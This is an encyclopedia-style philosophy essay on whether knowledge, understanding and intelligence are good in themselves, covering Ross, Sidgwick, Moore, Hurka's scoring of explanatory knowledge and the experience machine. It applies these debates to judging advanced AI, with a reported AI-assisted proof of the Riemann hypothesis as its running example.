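# Whether Greater Intelligence and Knowledge Are Good in Themselves, and How This Bears on Judging Advanced AI

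## What it means to call intelligence or knowledge good in itself

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from what it leads to. Philosophers have argued since Plato about which things have it. Almost all of them count pleasure, and many add knowledge. William Frankena's 1973 list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) ranks among the most comprehensive, includes truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, but not intelligence. The question matters in practice now that AI systems can do work that used to take the best human minds. If knowledge is good in itself, a machine that produces a great deal of it may be worth having even if it never cures a disease or makes anyone richer. Otherwise, the machine's value depends on how useful that knowledge is.

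Suppose an AI system proves a deep theorem that will never have any application. The proof sits on a disk, and nobody ever learns that it exists. Is the world better with the proof than it would have been without it?

Something close to this has happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts its length at 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose, and that such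 a version would run to 60,000 pages. (Alpöge had first said over 250,000, and then admitted that this was a joke.)

In the real case, mathematicians know about the Riemann proof and are trying to get something readable out of it, and it may well turn out to be useful, so a person can be glad of it for many reasons. The invented case removes those reasons and leaves only the question of whether the proof was worth having for itself.

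### Good in itself, good for someone, good period

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it helps bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) traces a chain in which money is good because it buys a house in a desirable school district, the house is good because it leads to an adequate education, and the education may in turn be good only for something further. The chain has to end in something whose goodness does not depend on what it leads to, and that thing has intrinsic value. Many things have both kinds of value. Knowledge of how an infection spreads, for example, saves lives and may also be good in itself.

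The theorem in the invented case has no instrumental value, by stipulation. So if the world is better for it, something in the case has intrinsic value, though it isn't obvious what. A file on a disk is knowledge only if someone or something knows what it contains, and whether an AI system can know this is a large, separate question.

G. E. Moore, who did much to set up the modern debate, proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. The example of the unread theorem is already close to such a test. Some philosophers reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and use "final" for the broader kind, the value a thing has for its own sake. The stock example of final value, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, is a dress that belonged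 to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake more than an exact replica, although the only difference is who owned it. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, uses "intrinsic" in the broader sense and argues that the choice makes no substantive difference. The broader sense is also more convenient for discussing knowledge, since a belief counts as knowledge only if it matches something outside the believer's head.

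A more important distinction is between being good *for* someone and being good simply. Something is good for an individual when it makes that individual's life go better. Lin (2024), in *Prudential Value and Impersonal Value*, contrasts this with impersonal value, which a thing has when it is good simply, or "from the point of view of the universe". A thing with impersonal value makes the world better, whether or not it is good for anyone in particular. For example, a villain's good health is good for the villain, and not only as a means to something else, but one may well deny that it is a good thing that the villain is healthy.

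Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself may therefore believe either that it directly benefits whoever has it, as health does, or that it makes the world better whether or not the knower gains. In ordinary life it is hard to tell which of these a person believes, because human knowledge always belongs to someone who might be benefiting. The two views can have different implications for the unread theorem. On the first, the theorem improves nothing unless the AI system is the kind of thing that can benefit, while on the second it can make the world better even if the system can't benefit.

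A benefit counts in the relevant sense only if it goes to a being with moral standing, meaning one whose interests count for their own sake. People also use "good for" in a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value theory points out that people will say an outfit is not good for a tan line, but nobody proposes to add the welfare of tan lines to the sum of what is good. More memory may be good for a computer in this weaker sense.

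Some philosophers think the second view is confused. Philippa Foot argued that talk of what is good, period, can be read as shorthand for what is good for some unmentioned person, and Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. Moore, by contrast, struggled to make sense of "good for". In *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, Abma reviews the attempts to show that one concept or the other is incoherent or superfluous, and judges that none has yet been decisive. Abma suggests asking instead which kind of value would account for our considered judgements about what is valuable.

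The unread theorem is a fair case for that purpose, but probably an imperfect one. It is hard to picture a beautiful proof without also picturing somebody admiring it, so a reader who is slightly inclined to say that the world is better for containing the theorem may have imagined an admirer without noticing.

A good can be intrinsic and still have little value, because "intrinsic" describes where the value comes from, not how much there is. It makes little sense to ask whether pleasure or knowledge is better without specifying how much of each is being compared. Someone could accept that a theorem no one reads makes the world better and still think that one child's toothache outweighs it.

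### Intelligence, knowledge and understanding

A person who says that AI will make the world smarter may mean any of three things, and each can exist without much of the other two.

Intelligence is the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems across many tasks. Some writers on AI use the word more narrowly, to mean only skill at reaching goals. Like any capacity, intelligence can be used without success. Suppose a forger gives a brilliant detective only fake evidence. The detective reasons superbly but reaches a false theory of the crime, and so doesn't know who committed it or understand why.

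Knowledge is a state, roughly that of holding a true belief for good reasons, though philosophers have spent decades on cases in which a well-supported belief is true only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who knows that it is raining just by opening their eyes, with no idea why it rains or when it will stop. That takes hardly any intelligence and involves no understanding. Less trivial facts can also be known without being understood. Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but on the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's view, they would still want to ask how the moon's pull moves the water, and would be right to.

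Understanding means grasping why something is so and how truths explain one another. This grasp lets people reason about unfamiliar cases. Mechanics who understand engines, for example, can make sense of one they have never seen and predict what will happen if one part changes. Understanding also comes in degrees, but according to Jonathan Kvanvig, knowledge does not.

Pritchard argues that someone can understand why something happened without knowing why. In his example, faulty wiring causes a house fire, but nearly every available source gives a plausible and mistaken explanation. The owner happens to consult the one source that is right. Pritchard holds that the owner now understands why the house burned down but does not know why, because the owner could so easily have picked a wrong source. This understanding requires no special intelligence either. Other philosophers, including Stephen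 Grimm, reply that luck undermines understanding just as it undermines knowledge, and if they are right, the example fails. The case that knowledge can exist without understanding is much stronger, and AI has recently produced that combination on a large scale.

The Riemann hypothesis is the obvious example. Several independent checking programs have accepted the proof, so mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them could explain why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that the "hows" and "whys" are missing but the truth of the matter seems settled. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that the 17 million lines aren't a proof at all, because a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and has to give human beings insight.

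This is partly a dispute over the word "proof", and nobody can settle what is valuable by redefining a word. But the complaint doesn't depend on the definition. The Riemann proof has so far achieved rather little if the point of mathematics is for people to understand things, but an enormous amount if the point is to establish deep truths. So two people can agree on every fact about the proof and still disagree about how good it is.

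### Theories of value

Behind any answer about the theorem stands some wider theory of what is good.

Hedonism, the simplest theory, holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. For a hedonist, the unread theorem adds nothing of value unless the AI system enjoyed proving it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give a person the illusion, and therefore the pleasure, of any activity they like. Hedonism implies that a lifetime on the machine would be ideal, but Nozick and many others find the prospect repellent. A natural explanation is that the person on the machine knows almost nothing true about their situation and never actually does anything.

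According to desire theories, getting what they want is good for people. Hurka recalls that Freud, at the end of his life, refused painkillers so that he could think clearly. A hedonist has to say that Freud chose wrongly if the drugs would have left him better off in pleasure and pain. A desire theorist can say that clear thinking was better for Freud because he wanted it more. But then clear thinking was valuable because he wanted it. On this theory, somebody who would rather be on the experience machine is better off there, and a theorem that nobody wanted has no value.

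Objective list theory holds that a life goes well by containing certain goods, typically including knowledge, achievement and friendship. Pleasure is at most one of these goods. The theory concerns what is good for the one living the life, so it applies only to knowers whose lives can go well or badly. On its own, it does not imply that an unread theorem makes the world better.

Perfectionism is the view that certain states, such as knowledge and achievement, are good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. It overlaps considerably with objective-list theories. One difference, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), is that a perfectionist can admire an excellent life even when living it greatly reduces the person's well-being. Perfectionists also disagree about where the value comes from. Aristotle and his followers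 derive it from human nature, arguing that people are essentially rational and so a good human life develops reason. Others name the goods without appealing to human nature, and then need to explain why they include these goods and not others.

Both of those versions are about human lives, so they don't directly apply to a theorem that no human ever encounters. A further version, nonhumanistic perfectionism, isn't limited to human lives. Some people think that parts of the natural world would be valuable even if no humans existed, and others that great achievements in art and science have value beyond their effect on human lives. Of the theories here, this one fits best with the ideas that an unread theorem has value and that intelligent machines might add to the value of the universe simply by what they know and do. But a nonhumanistic perfectionist still has to decide whether a machine's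 proof is an achievement.

A mixed theory can place most of the value in the combination of an activity and pleasure in it. On Hurka's reading, John Stuart Mill held that an activity such as reading poetry and bodily pleasure each have little value by themselves, but that reading poetry with pleasure in it is very good. If knowledge works the same way, then knowledge that nobody enjoys is worth little, however deep it is. How we judge AI would then depend on whether the systems feel anything.

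### What this has to do with judging AI

De Toffoli and Duede recount that between May and November 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects the Riemann proof to be remembered as the turning point after which people accepted that machines were better than humans at mathematics, perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

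People usually argue that more intelligent AI would be good because it would bring cures, wealth and an end to poverty. This argument treats intelligence as instrumentally good, so it depends on whether the cures work, who gets them and what else comes with them. A person can accept all of this without thinking that intelligence is good in itself. The argument also justifies only as much intelligence as the cures require. If a modest system could produce them, the argument would give no reason to build a vastly more intelligent one.

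People who describe intelligence as the next step in cosmic evolution are usually claiming that it is good in itself. They treat the spread of more capable minds as good whether or not any human benefits. AI successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence even if humans die out, generally relies on a claim like this. But one could also argue for it on the grounds that the successors would be happier than humans are, which a hedonist could accept. Findings about medicine or wages can neither support nor refute an intrinsic claim, so it helps to notice when someone switches between claims about the benefits of intelligence and claims about its intrinsic value, as a speaker who is losing an argument about jobs might do.

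Anyone who assesses advanced AI takes a position, knowingly or not, on what is good (pleasure, satisfied desire, knowledge, understanding, intelligence itself, or some mixture), who or what can have that good in a way that counts, and how its distribution matters. Suppose that a thousand copies of one AI system all know the same theorem. If value simply adds up, as Bentham thought it did for pleasure, this is a thousand times as good as one copy knowing it, which seems odd for knowledge. Other views care about how equally people share in what is good or, like Nietzsche's, about how much the most excellent few achieve. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Two people might agree that knowledge is good in itself and that machines can have it, yet disagree over whether one superb mind in an ignorant world is better than a world in which everybody knows a fair amount.

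## Arguments that knowledge is good in itself

Most philosophers who think knowledge is good in itself don't try to derive its value from anything more basic, just as few people try to derive the badness of pain. Instead they describe a case in which knowledge brings no other benefit, and ask whether it still seems worth having. The unread theorem is such a case, but it isn't clear that anyone in it knows anything. The best-known arguments avoid this doubt because they are about human beings.

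### Two worlds that differ only in knowledge

W. D. Ross, an Oxford moral philosopher, gave the simplest of these arguments in chapter 5 of *The Right and the Good* (1930). He compares two worlds whose people are equally virtuous and have the same amount of pleasure, divided in the same way between the good and the bad. In one world, people understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thinks this world is plainly better. Since the two differ only in knowledge, knowledge must be what makes it better, and not by making people happier or more virtuous.

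A hedonist can deny that the first world is better. A more serious reply is that readers who prefer it haven't really imagined what Ross asked them to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* describes this reply to Ross's parallel argument about virtue, which compares a world of virtuous people with an equally pleasant world of vicious people. Virtuous people normally cause more pleasure than vicious ones, so a reader who prefers their world may be counting on extra pleasure that Ross has ruled out. Ross answers by supposing that the virtuous world also has much more disease, which cancels the extra pleasure. But then the hedonist can say that virtuous people are more likely to find a cure, so their world still has better prospects.

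This reply is even stronger for knowledge, because people would need to understand the laws of nature to find a cure. But a defender of Ross can pick a less useful kind of knowledge. Suppose that people in one world know how the first stars formed, while people in the other believe a false story about it and enjoy the story just as much. Suppose also that an asteroid will destroy both worlds next week, so nobody will ever use the truth. It is still natural to think the first world is slightly better. But this preference is much weaker than the one Ross relied on, which suggests that the usefulness of knowledge partly explains the preference in his version.

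### Sidgwick's explanation

The hedonists Ross was arguing against had already thought hard about such cases. In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), a defence of hedonism, Sidgwick offers an explanation of why people value knowledge so highly if only happiness is good in itself.

Sidgwick grants that people can prefer truth to comforting fictions even when they expect the truth to be more painful, and regardless of how they expect to feel later. He also sees that they want their minds to stand in a certain relation to the world, not just to have a certain feeling. If they found out afterwards that their supposed truth was false, they would think they had chosen wrongly, even though believing it had felt exactly as it would have if it were true. But Sidgwick denies that this relation is worth anything apart from the happiness it leads to.

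Sidgwick gives two reasons for thinking that knowledge is valuable only for the happiness it brings. First, when he reflects calmly, he can justify the importance he gives to knowledge only by pointing to the happiness of sentient beings. Second, he observes that people generally honour knowledge roughly in proportion to how fruitful it is. They also respect research with no obvious use, but experience has taught them that useless knowledge can suddenly become useful, and that one field can throw light on another that seemed remote. Even a permanently useless inquiry gives the inquirer the innocent pleasures of curiosity and keeps up habits of mind that tend to produce useful results elsewhere. And when people seriously question whether some branch of science should continue, as they did over experiments on live animals in Sidgwick's time, both sides argue mostly about the benefits and harms.

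Sidgwick adds that people often find more happiness when they aren't aiming at it. Someone who loves truth for its own sake will probably enjoy inquiry more than someone who keeps checking whether it is making them happy. So a sensible hedonist would raise children to love truth that way, and those children might well grow up to agree with Ross about the two worlds. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that Ross is right.

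This is a serious difficulty for any argument that relies on our reactions to cases, but it isn't decisive, because explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. For example, there are good evolutionary explanations of why people think pain is bad, and it is bad. The pattern of admiration that Sidgwick describes also fits the view that knowledge is valuable both in itself and for its effects. If that view is right, we would expect people to give more credit for a discovery that is interesting and saves lives than for one that is only interesting. Sidgwick also admits that his appeal to common sense can't be completely convincing, since several "cultivated persons" regard knowledge as an end in itself.

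Ross later criticized a different attempt to explain away the value of knowledge. The philosopher C. A. Campbell had suggested that calling knowledge good means, roughly, that human beings have a lasting liking for it for its own sake. In *The Nature of Goodness*, one of his Gifford Lectures, Ross replies that if this were right, knowledge would have been bad at any time when people disliked it, and could become bad again. He thinks we can be certain that knowledge is better than ignorance and error whether or not anyone likes it. This is a good reply to Campbell but a weak objection to Sidgwick, who never claimed that knowledge is good because people like it. But Sidgwick must accept that if ignorance made everyone happier in the long run, ignorance would be better. Many people will find that hard to believe, and no further argument seems likely to persuade either side.

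Sidgwick's last challenge to his opponents is to say how much knowledge is worth how much happiness. Anyone who believes in several intrinsic goods must sometimes choose between them, and he could find no systematic way to do so except by asking how much happiness each produces. Ross ranks virtue first, then knowledge, then pleasure, but he holds that no amount of pleasure can equal any amount of virtue. This implies that a very painful world could be better than a very pleasant one because its people had committed one fewer minor sin, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reasonably calls hard to believe. A defender of knowledge would do better to admit that there is no formula, and to point out that people regularly weigh a friend's feelings against the truth without one. Hedonism would make such choices simpler, but that isn't enough to show that it's true.

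### Can anyone coherently deny that truth is good?

John Finnis, a philosopher of law, tries to avoid this exchange of intuitions. He holds that the good of knowledge is self-evident and needs no proof, but he also thinks he can show that people who deny it contradict themselves. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, reproduces the argument in full. It has ten steps, several of which only do logical bookkeeping. The main ones are these:

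1. Anyone who seriously asserts something thereby takes on a commitment to believing it.
2. They also take on a commitment to its being worth asserting, and worth asserting because it is true.
3. They also take on a commitment to believing that truth is a good worth pursuing or knowing.
4. Suppose, then, that someone asserts that truth is not a good worth pursuing or knowing. By step 1 they have to believe what they have just said, and by step 3 they have to believe the opposite.

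Finnis borrowed the method from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who had analysed several ways a statement can defeat itself. For example, a person who seriously asserts "I believe nothing" is committed to believing at least that.

Brandon accepts the first two steps but objects to the third. "Truth is worth knowing" could mean that some truths are worth knowing or that all of them are. A person who seriously asserts something does seem committed to the view that the truth they are asserting matters. But asserting it does not commit them to caring about every other truth, and Finnis needs the claim about all truths because he concludes that it is always better to believe what is true than what is false. Finnis does say that not all truths are *equally* worth knowing, but on his view every truth is still worth something. As Brandon points out, almost nobody has ever denied the weaker claim that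 some truths matter.

A hedonist can also object that even if asserting something commits a speaker to thinking that its truth matters, it doesn't commit them to thinking that truth matters *for its own sake*. Sidgwick could consistently say that knowledge is only instrumentally good, and that this is worth saying because it is true and people who believe it will make better decisions.

A claim can also be true even if nobody could coherently assert it. Brandon's example is Descartes, who could never coherently have asserted that he was not thinking. Descartes is now dead, so it is true that he is not thinking. In the same way, truth might be worthless even if nobody could coherently say so. *What Good is Truth?* (2015) agrees that the sceptic's self-contradiction never establishes by itself that knowledge is good, but reports that Finnis claims only that it should persuade sceptics to stop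 doubting idly. Given Brandon's objection, though, the argument doesn't achieve even this more modest aim against a hedonist, who never doubted that truths are useful.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most famous argument against hedonism, and people often use it to argue that knowledge is good in itself. If a lifetime of illusory pleasure, floating in a tank, is not ideal, then something besides pleasure must be good in itself.

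Showing that this "something else" includes knowledge takes a further step, because the person in the tank is missing several things. Nozick thought that we want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people haven't made. Hurka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, says in the first of his 2023 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford that the person in the machine mainly lacks achievement and knowledge, especially knowledge of their own place in the world.

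The usual objection is that our reactions to the machine aren't reliable. People may be afraid that it will break down, or reluctant to give up the life they are used to. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to suppose that they had been on such a machine all along and could now choose to leave it. Nearly half said they would stay, so at least part of the refusal to plug in is probably attachment to the life one already has. But more than half chose to leave, even though that meant giving up the only life they had known, so attachment can't easily explain everything.

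### Moore's alternative

A different objection is that knowledge has little value by itself, even though life on the machine is bad partly because it involves false belief. G. E. Moore held this view, and had thought of something like the experience machine seventy years before Nozick.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore imagines a single person who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, but the scenery and people aren't real. He compares this with a universe in which they exist just as the person believes. Moore thinks the second is much better, partly because it contains more good things, such as the people, but also simply because the person's beliefs are true.

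Moore holds that knowledge has "little or no value by itself" but can add a great deal to the value of a whole. This is possible under his principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that someone loves a friend. The love would be worth little without any awareness of the friend's qualities. A cold awareness of those qualities would also be worth little, as would the bare true belief that the friend exists. Together, these make one of the best things there is. If the friend is imaginary, the whole is much worse, even though most of its parts remain.

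Moore also compares believing in something with merely imagining it. Someone who enjoys a painting of an imaginary landscape isn't making a mistake, because they don't believe the landscape exists. Moore thinks their enjoyment is better than that of a person who wrongly believes in a similar landscape, and worse than that of a person who sees a real one. So he values the truth of beliefs about things that people love or admire, rather than truth in general. He thinks most knowledge matters chiefly because it is useful.

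This explains people's horror at the experience machine at least as well as the claim that knowledge is good in itself. When people imagine life in the tank, they usually think of a spouse who doesn't exist or a novel that nobody wrote. They don't often think of false beliefs about the boiling point of water, though the machine might supply many of those too. Ross's two worlds are harder for Moore to explain. But the people in Ross's better world presumably sometimes find the laws of the universe beautiful, so Moore can say that their knowledge improves their enjoyment.

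Ross and Moore would disagree about an expert who knows all of physics but takes no interest in it. Ross would say that the expert's knowledge is a considerable good. On Moore's view, it is worth almost nothing until someone appreciates what is known. It is hard to be confident about this case, and the truth may lie somewhere between the two views. The disagreement matters because, on Moore's view, a great increase in knowledge that nobody enjoys would make the world hardly any better.

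### Why knowledge might be better than true belief

This section has so far used "knowledge" and "true belief" more or less interchangeably, but why anyone thinks knowledge is better is a problem that goes back to Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as a man who knows the way.

Plato answers that people tend to lose true beliefs unless they work out why those beliefs are true. A traveller who is only guessing the way may lose confidence and turn back when the road bends unexpectedly. This is sensible, but it only gives knowledge more instrumental value, and not in every case, because some people stubbornly hold on to lucky guesses.

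Reliability doesn't obviously make knowledge better than true belief either. Some philosophers say that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Linda Zagzebski replies that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. If all we want is the truth, and we already have it, it is hard to see why it should matter how we got it.

Ross's own answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, was that knowledge is a direct or logically compelled grasp of a fact and comes with certainty, while opinion always owes something to wishes, hopes, fears or chance associations of ideas. But this is unfair to careful opinion. Someone who uses excellent polling to conclude, with 84% confidence, that a candidate will win needn't be engaging in wishful thinking. And if knowledge requires complete certainty, most of science isn't knowledge,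 which would be an odd result for someone who wants to praise knowledge.

Hurka gives the most detailed reply. He treats knowledge as a compound of belief, truth and justification, and holds that belief alone is worth nothing. A true belief has some value even if it is a fluke, because the believer's mind matches the world, and a justified belief has some value even if it is false, because the believer has responded rationally to evidence. Hurka tentatively ranks justification above truth. He thinks a scientist who studies the evidence carefully and arrives at a false theory has done better than one who guesses the right theory with no evidence. He explains justification in terms of evidence rather than reliability, because he doubts that the mere existence of reliable thermometers makes the world much better.

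Knowledge is better than a lucky guess because it has justification as well as truth. But that doesn't explain why knowledge should be better than a belief that is merely justified and true. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that such a belief may not be knowledge. In one of his cases, you have good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and you infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. Your belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

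Hurka's diagnosis is that the truth and the justification have nothing to do with each other. Your evidence is about Jones, while the fact that makes your belief true is about Brown. In real knowledge, he proposes, the facts that make a belief true must help explain why the believer is justified in holding it. If you see a sheep in a field, the sheep causes your visual experience, and that experience is your evidence. Here he uses Moore's principle of organic unities. If truth and justification are each worth five units alone, then together they might be worth fifteen and not ten when they are connected in this way. (The numbers are only an illustration, and Hurka leaves open whether the connection adds a lot or a little.)

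The proposal also lets Hurka explain why most philosophers judge two cases with the same odds differently. Suppose you hold one of a thousand lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. You believe that you lost, and you did. Most philosophers say that you don't know it. Now suppose you drop a bag down a rubbish chute in which 999 bags out of a thousand reach the bottom. If you believe that yours did, and you're right, most philosophers say that you know it. The difference is that you saw yourself drop the bag, which is part of what caused it to reach the bottom, whereas your evidence about the lottery has no connection with the draw.

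Other cases are harder for Hurka's account. Suppose you see a white furry animal in a field and conclude that there is a sheep there. The animal is a sheepdog, but it is in the field only because it followed a sheep, which is standing behind it out of sight. The sheep helps to explain your evidence, yet surely you don't know that it is there. Hurka responds by adding a condition. Believers usually assume something about how their evidence connects with the facts, such as that they are looking directly at the sheep, and this assumption must also be true and justified. The condition works, but it complicates the account, and Hurka himself thinks that an intrinsic good should have a fairly simple rationale. Still, the case doesn't undermine his basic idea that two good features of a belief may be worth more when one helps to explain the other.

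### A law of nature and the blades of grass on a lawn

People who say that knowledge is good in itself are often asked about useless trivia. Hurka recalls being asked, in an unsuccessful job interview at Harvard with Nozick among the interviewers, whether it is intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island. He says he could have had a better answer.

Hurka now says that trivial knowledge, such as how many blades of grass there are in a lawn, has a little value, but so little that it is almost never worth the effort of getting it. He thinks knowing a fundamental law of nature is worth far more, for two reasons. The first is that the law covers more of the world. It applies to all objects at all times, while the fact about the grass concerns one lawn at one moment. Hurka thinks the gains in value must get smaller as coverage increases, and that they have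 an upper limit. If value rose in direct proportion to coverage, knowing a law would be worth implausibly more than knowing any particular fact.

The second reason, which Hurka suspects may matter more, is how many other truths a person has used a given truth to explain. Someone who understands the law of gravity can use it to explain why apples fall, why the moon stays in orbit and why there are tides, whereas the number of blades of grass explains nothing. In Hurka's deliberately simple scoring system, each truth a person knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other known truth they have used it to explain, directly or through intermediate steps.

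| What the person knows | How the units add up | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven unconnected truths | Seven truths at 1 each | 7 |
| One truth that explains six others | Six at 1 each, and the top one at 7 | 13 |
| One truth that explains two others, each of which explains two more | Four at 1 each, two at 3 each, and the top one at 7 | 17 |

All three people know seven things, but the third person's knowledge has more than twice the value of the first's because of how the truths are connected. The law can be worth more than the fact about the grass because it can sit at the top of a structure and gain value from everything below it, while the fact about the grass can only be an isolated item worth one unit.

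Knowledge can rank high on one of these measures and low on the other. Hurka once came across a pond north of Toronto that seemed to be under study by university biologists, and imagined how much they would know about how changes in water temperature affected its species. Their knowledge would have covered only one pond, but it would have been highly connected. A student who has memorised a universal law but never used it to explain anything, on the other hand, has knowledge with enormous coverage but no explanatory connections.

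A false belief at the top of a structure doesn't take away the value of the truths below it. If the third person in the table has a baseless false belief at the top, the six truths below are still worth ten units. If the top belief is false but well supported by the evidence, Hurka suggests giving it half the usual value, or three and a half units, for a total of thirteen and a half. This seems about right for Newton's physics, which isn't strictly true but was an extraordinary intellectual achievement. Hurka also gives extra credit for precision and for explaining truths of very different kinds, as Newton did when he explained the motion of falling bodies and the planets with one theory.

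One worry about adding up units of knowledge is that enough trivia might outweigh a great discovery. If each fact about a lawn is worth something, a person who counted the grass on a million lawns would have more valuable knowledge than Newton. Hurka responds by sorting truths into kinds and saying that each additional truth of the same kind is worth rapidly less, so the millionth lawn would add practically nothing. He prefers this to saying that trivial knowledge has no value, because a sharp threshold would make a vast number of facts just below it count for less than a single fact just above it. He admits that the kinds aren't found in nature and that we have to draw them partly by asking which truths are worth knowing in addition to which others. This is a little circular, but it isn't obviously worse than what others have to do to compare pleasures or desires.

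Hurka's account doesn't refute Sidgwick. General laws are usually both more useful and more explanatory than isolated facts, so both philosophers can explain why we rank knowledge of the law above knowledge of the grass. A better test compares a truth that explains a great deal but is of no use to anyone, such as how the first stars formed, with one that is useful but explains nothing, such as a plumber's telephone number. Most people would find the astronomer's knowledge more impressive, even when they need a plumber. Sidgwick could attribute this to the pleasures of curiosity and the chance that astronomy will one day prove useful. That explanation is possible, but less direct than Hurka's.

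The scoring also helps with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians now know to be true without being able to say why. They had already proved many results on the assumption that it was true, and they now know those results as well. If the hypothesis explains these results, and doesn't merely imply them, it is well worth knowing because it explains so much. But nobody yet knows the deeper truths that would explain the hypothesis itself. That would be a reason to value the result highly and still want a proof that people can follow.

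### Whether understanding is the real good

If the value of knowledge depends so much on explanation, perhaps it is understanding, not knowledge, that is good in itself. Several philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, have drawn roughly this conclusion from the difficulty of the *Meno* problem. One attraction of this view is that it explains why the number of blades of grass isn't worth knowing, since there is nothing to understand. Another is that it becomes less important to say exactly what knowledge adds to true belief, because knowledge would no longer be the main thing of value.

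Hurka thinks the argument for the switch mistakenly assumes that a body of knowledge is worth only the sum of its separate items, so that any value in the connections between them must belong to something other than knowledge. But on Moore's principle, a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Understanding can therefore be an especially valuable form of knowledge, in which a person knows various truths and how some of them explain others.

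Hurka's opponents can point to cases in which someone seems to understand without knowing, like the owner of the burned house who happened to consult the one source that was right. Hurka replies that whether to call this understanding is a question about words. Beliefs that fall short of knowledge can stand in the same explanatory relations as knowledge, and when they do, they have some value, though less than knowledge has.

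The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the third row of the table, only seven of the seventeen units come from knowing the individual truths, and the other ten come from the explanatory connections. So Hurka already attributes most of the value of any well-organised body of knowledge to understanding. The two sides disagree mainly about isolated facts. If only understanding is good in itself, the knowledge of a person who has memorised an encyclopedia but sees no connections between the entries has no intrinsic value. On Hurka's view it has a fair amount, though much less than it could have had. Hurka seems right that learning one more fact leaves such a person slightly better off, but the improvement is too small to matter much.

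Ross later changed his account of the value again. In *The Nature of Goodness* he suggests that the mental activity that leads to knowledge may itself be good, when the thinker follows the principles of logic. Good reasoning would then be valuable even when it ends in a false conclusion. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this makes it hard for Ross to say why the activity is any better for reaching the truth, except that the truth is useful. That answer would concede much of the argument to Sidgwick.

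### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey mainly covered academic philosophers in English-speaking countries. Of those who answered a question about theories of well-being, about 53% accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 19% a desire theory, and 13% hedonism or a similar view on which only experiences count. On a separate question, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would.

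These figures show that hedonism is a minority view among philosophers, but they are weaker evidence about knowledge, because the survey had no question about what belongs on the objective list. Knowledge is a standard entry, but someone could list friendship, achievement and pleasure and leave it out, or could agree with Moore that it matters only as a part of other goods. The question was also about what makes a life go well for the person living it. A hedonist about well-being could still think that knowledge makes the world better without benefiting anyone, and someone who accepts an objective list could deny that anything is good in that way.

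The respondents were also an unusual group. People who become philosophers tend to love knowledge for its own sake, and often earn less because of it. Sidgwick would expect such people to believe that knowledge is good in itself whether or not it is. Their opinions probably count for something, since they have thought about the arguments more than most people. But many of them will have formed those opinions by considering the experience machine and similar cases, so the survey largely measures how philosophers react to the same few examples.

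## Whether intelligence is good in itself or only useful

Even if knowledge is good in itself, intelligence might not be. Knowledge is a kind of success, since a person who knows something has grasped a truth. Intelligence is a capacity, which people can have without using it or succeeding at anything. A defender of intelligence also can't simply borrow Ross's comparison of two worlds, because more intelligent people would normally know more, and a reader who preferred their world might be valuing their knowledge. A fair test has to hold knowledge and happiness fixed and vary only the intelligence.

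### An idle genius, a torturer and a sand-counter

Suppose two babies fall into a dreamless sleep soon after birth and never wake. One has a brain that would have made her the greatest mathematician of her century, while the other would have struggled with fractions. It is hard to believe that the mathematician's brain makes the world any better. Many people would find her fate sadder, but only because of what she would have discovered. If the loss lies in thinking that never happened, then the thinking has value, and the ability matters because it makes the thinking possible. The same seems true of a powerful AI model that nobody ever runs.

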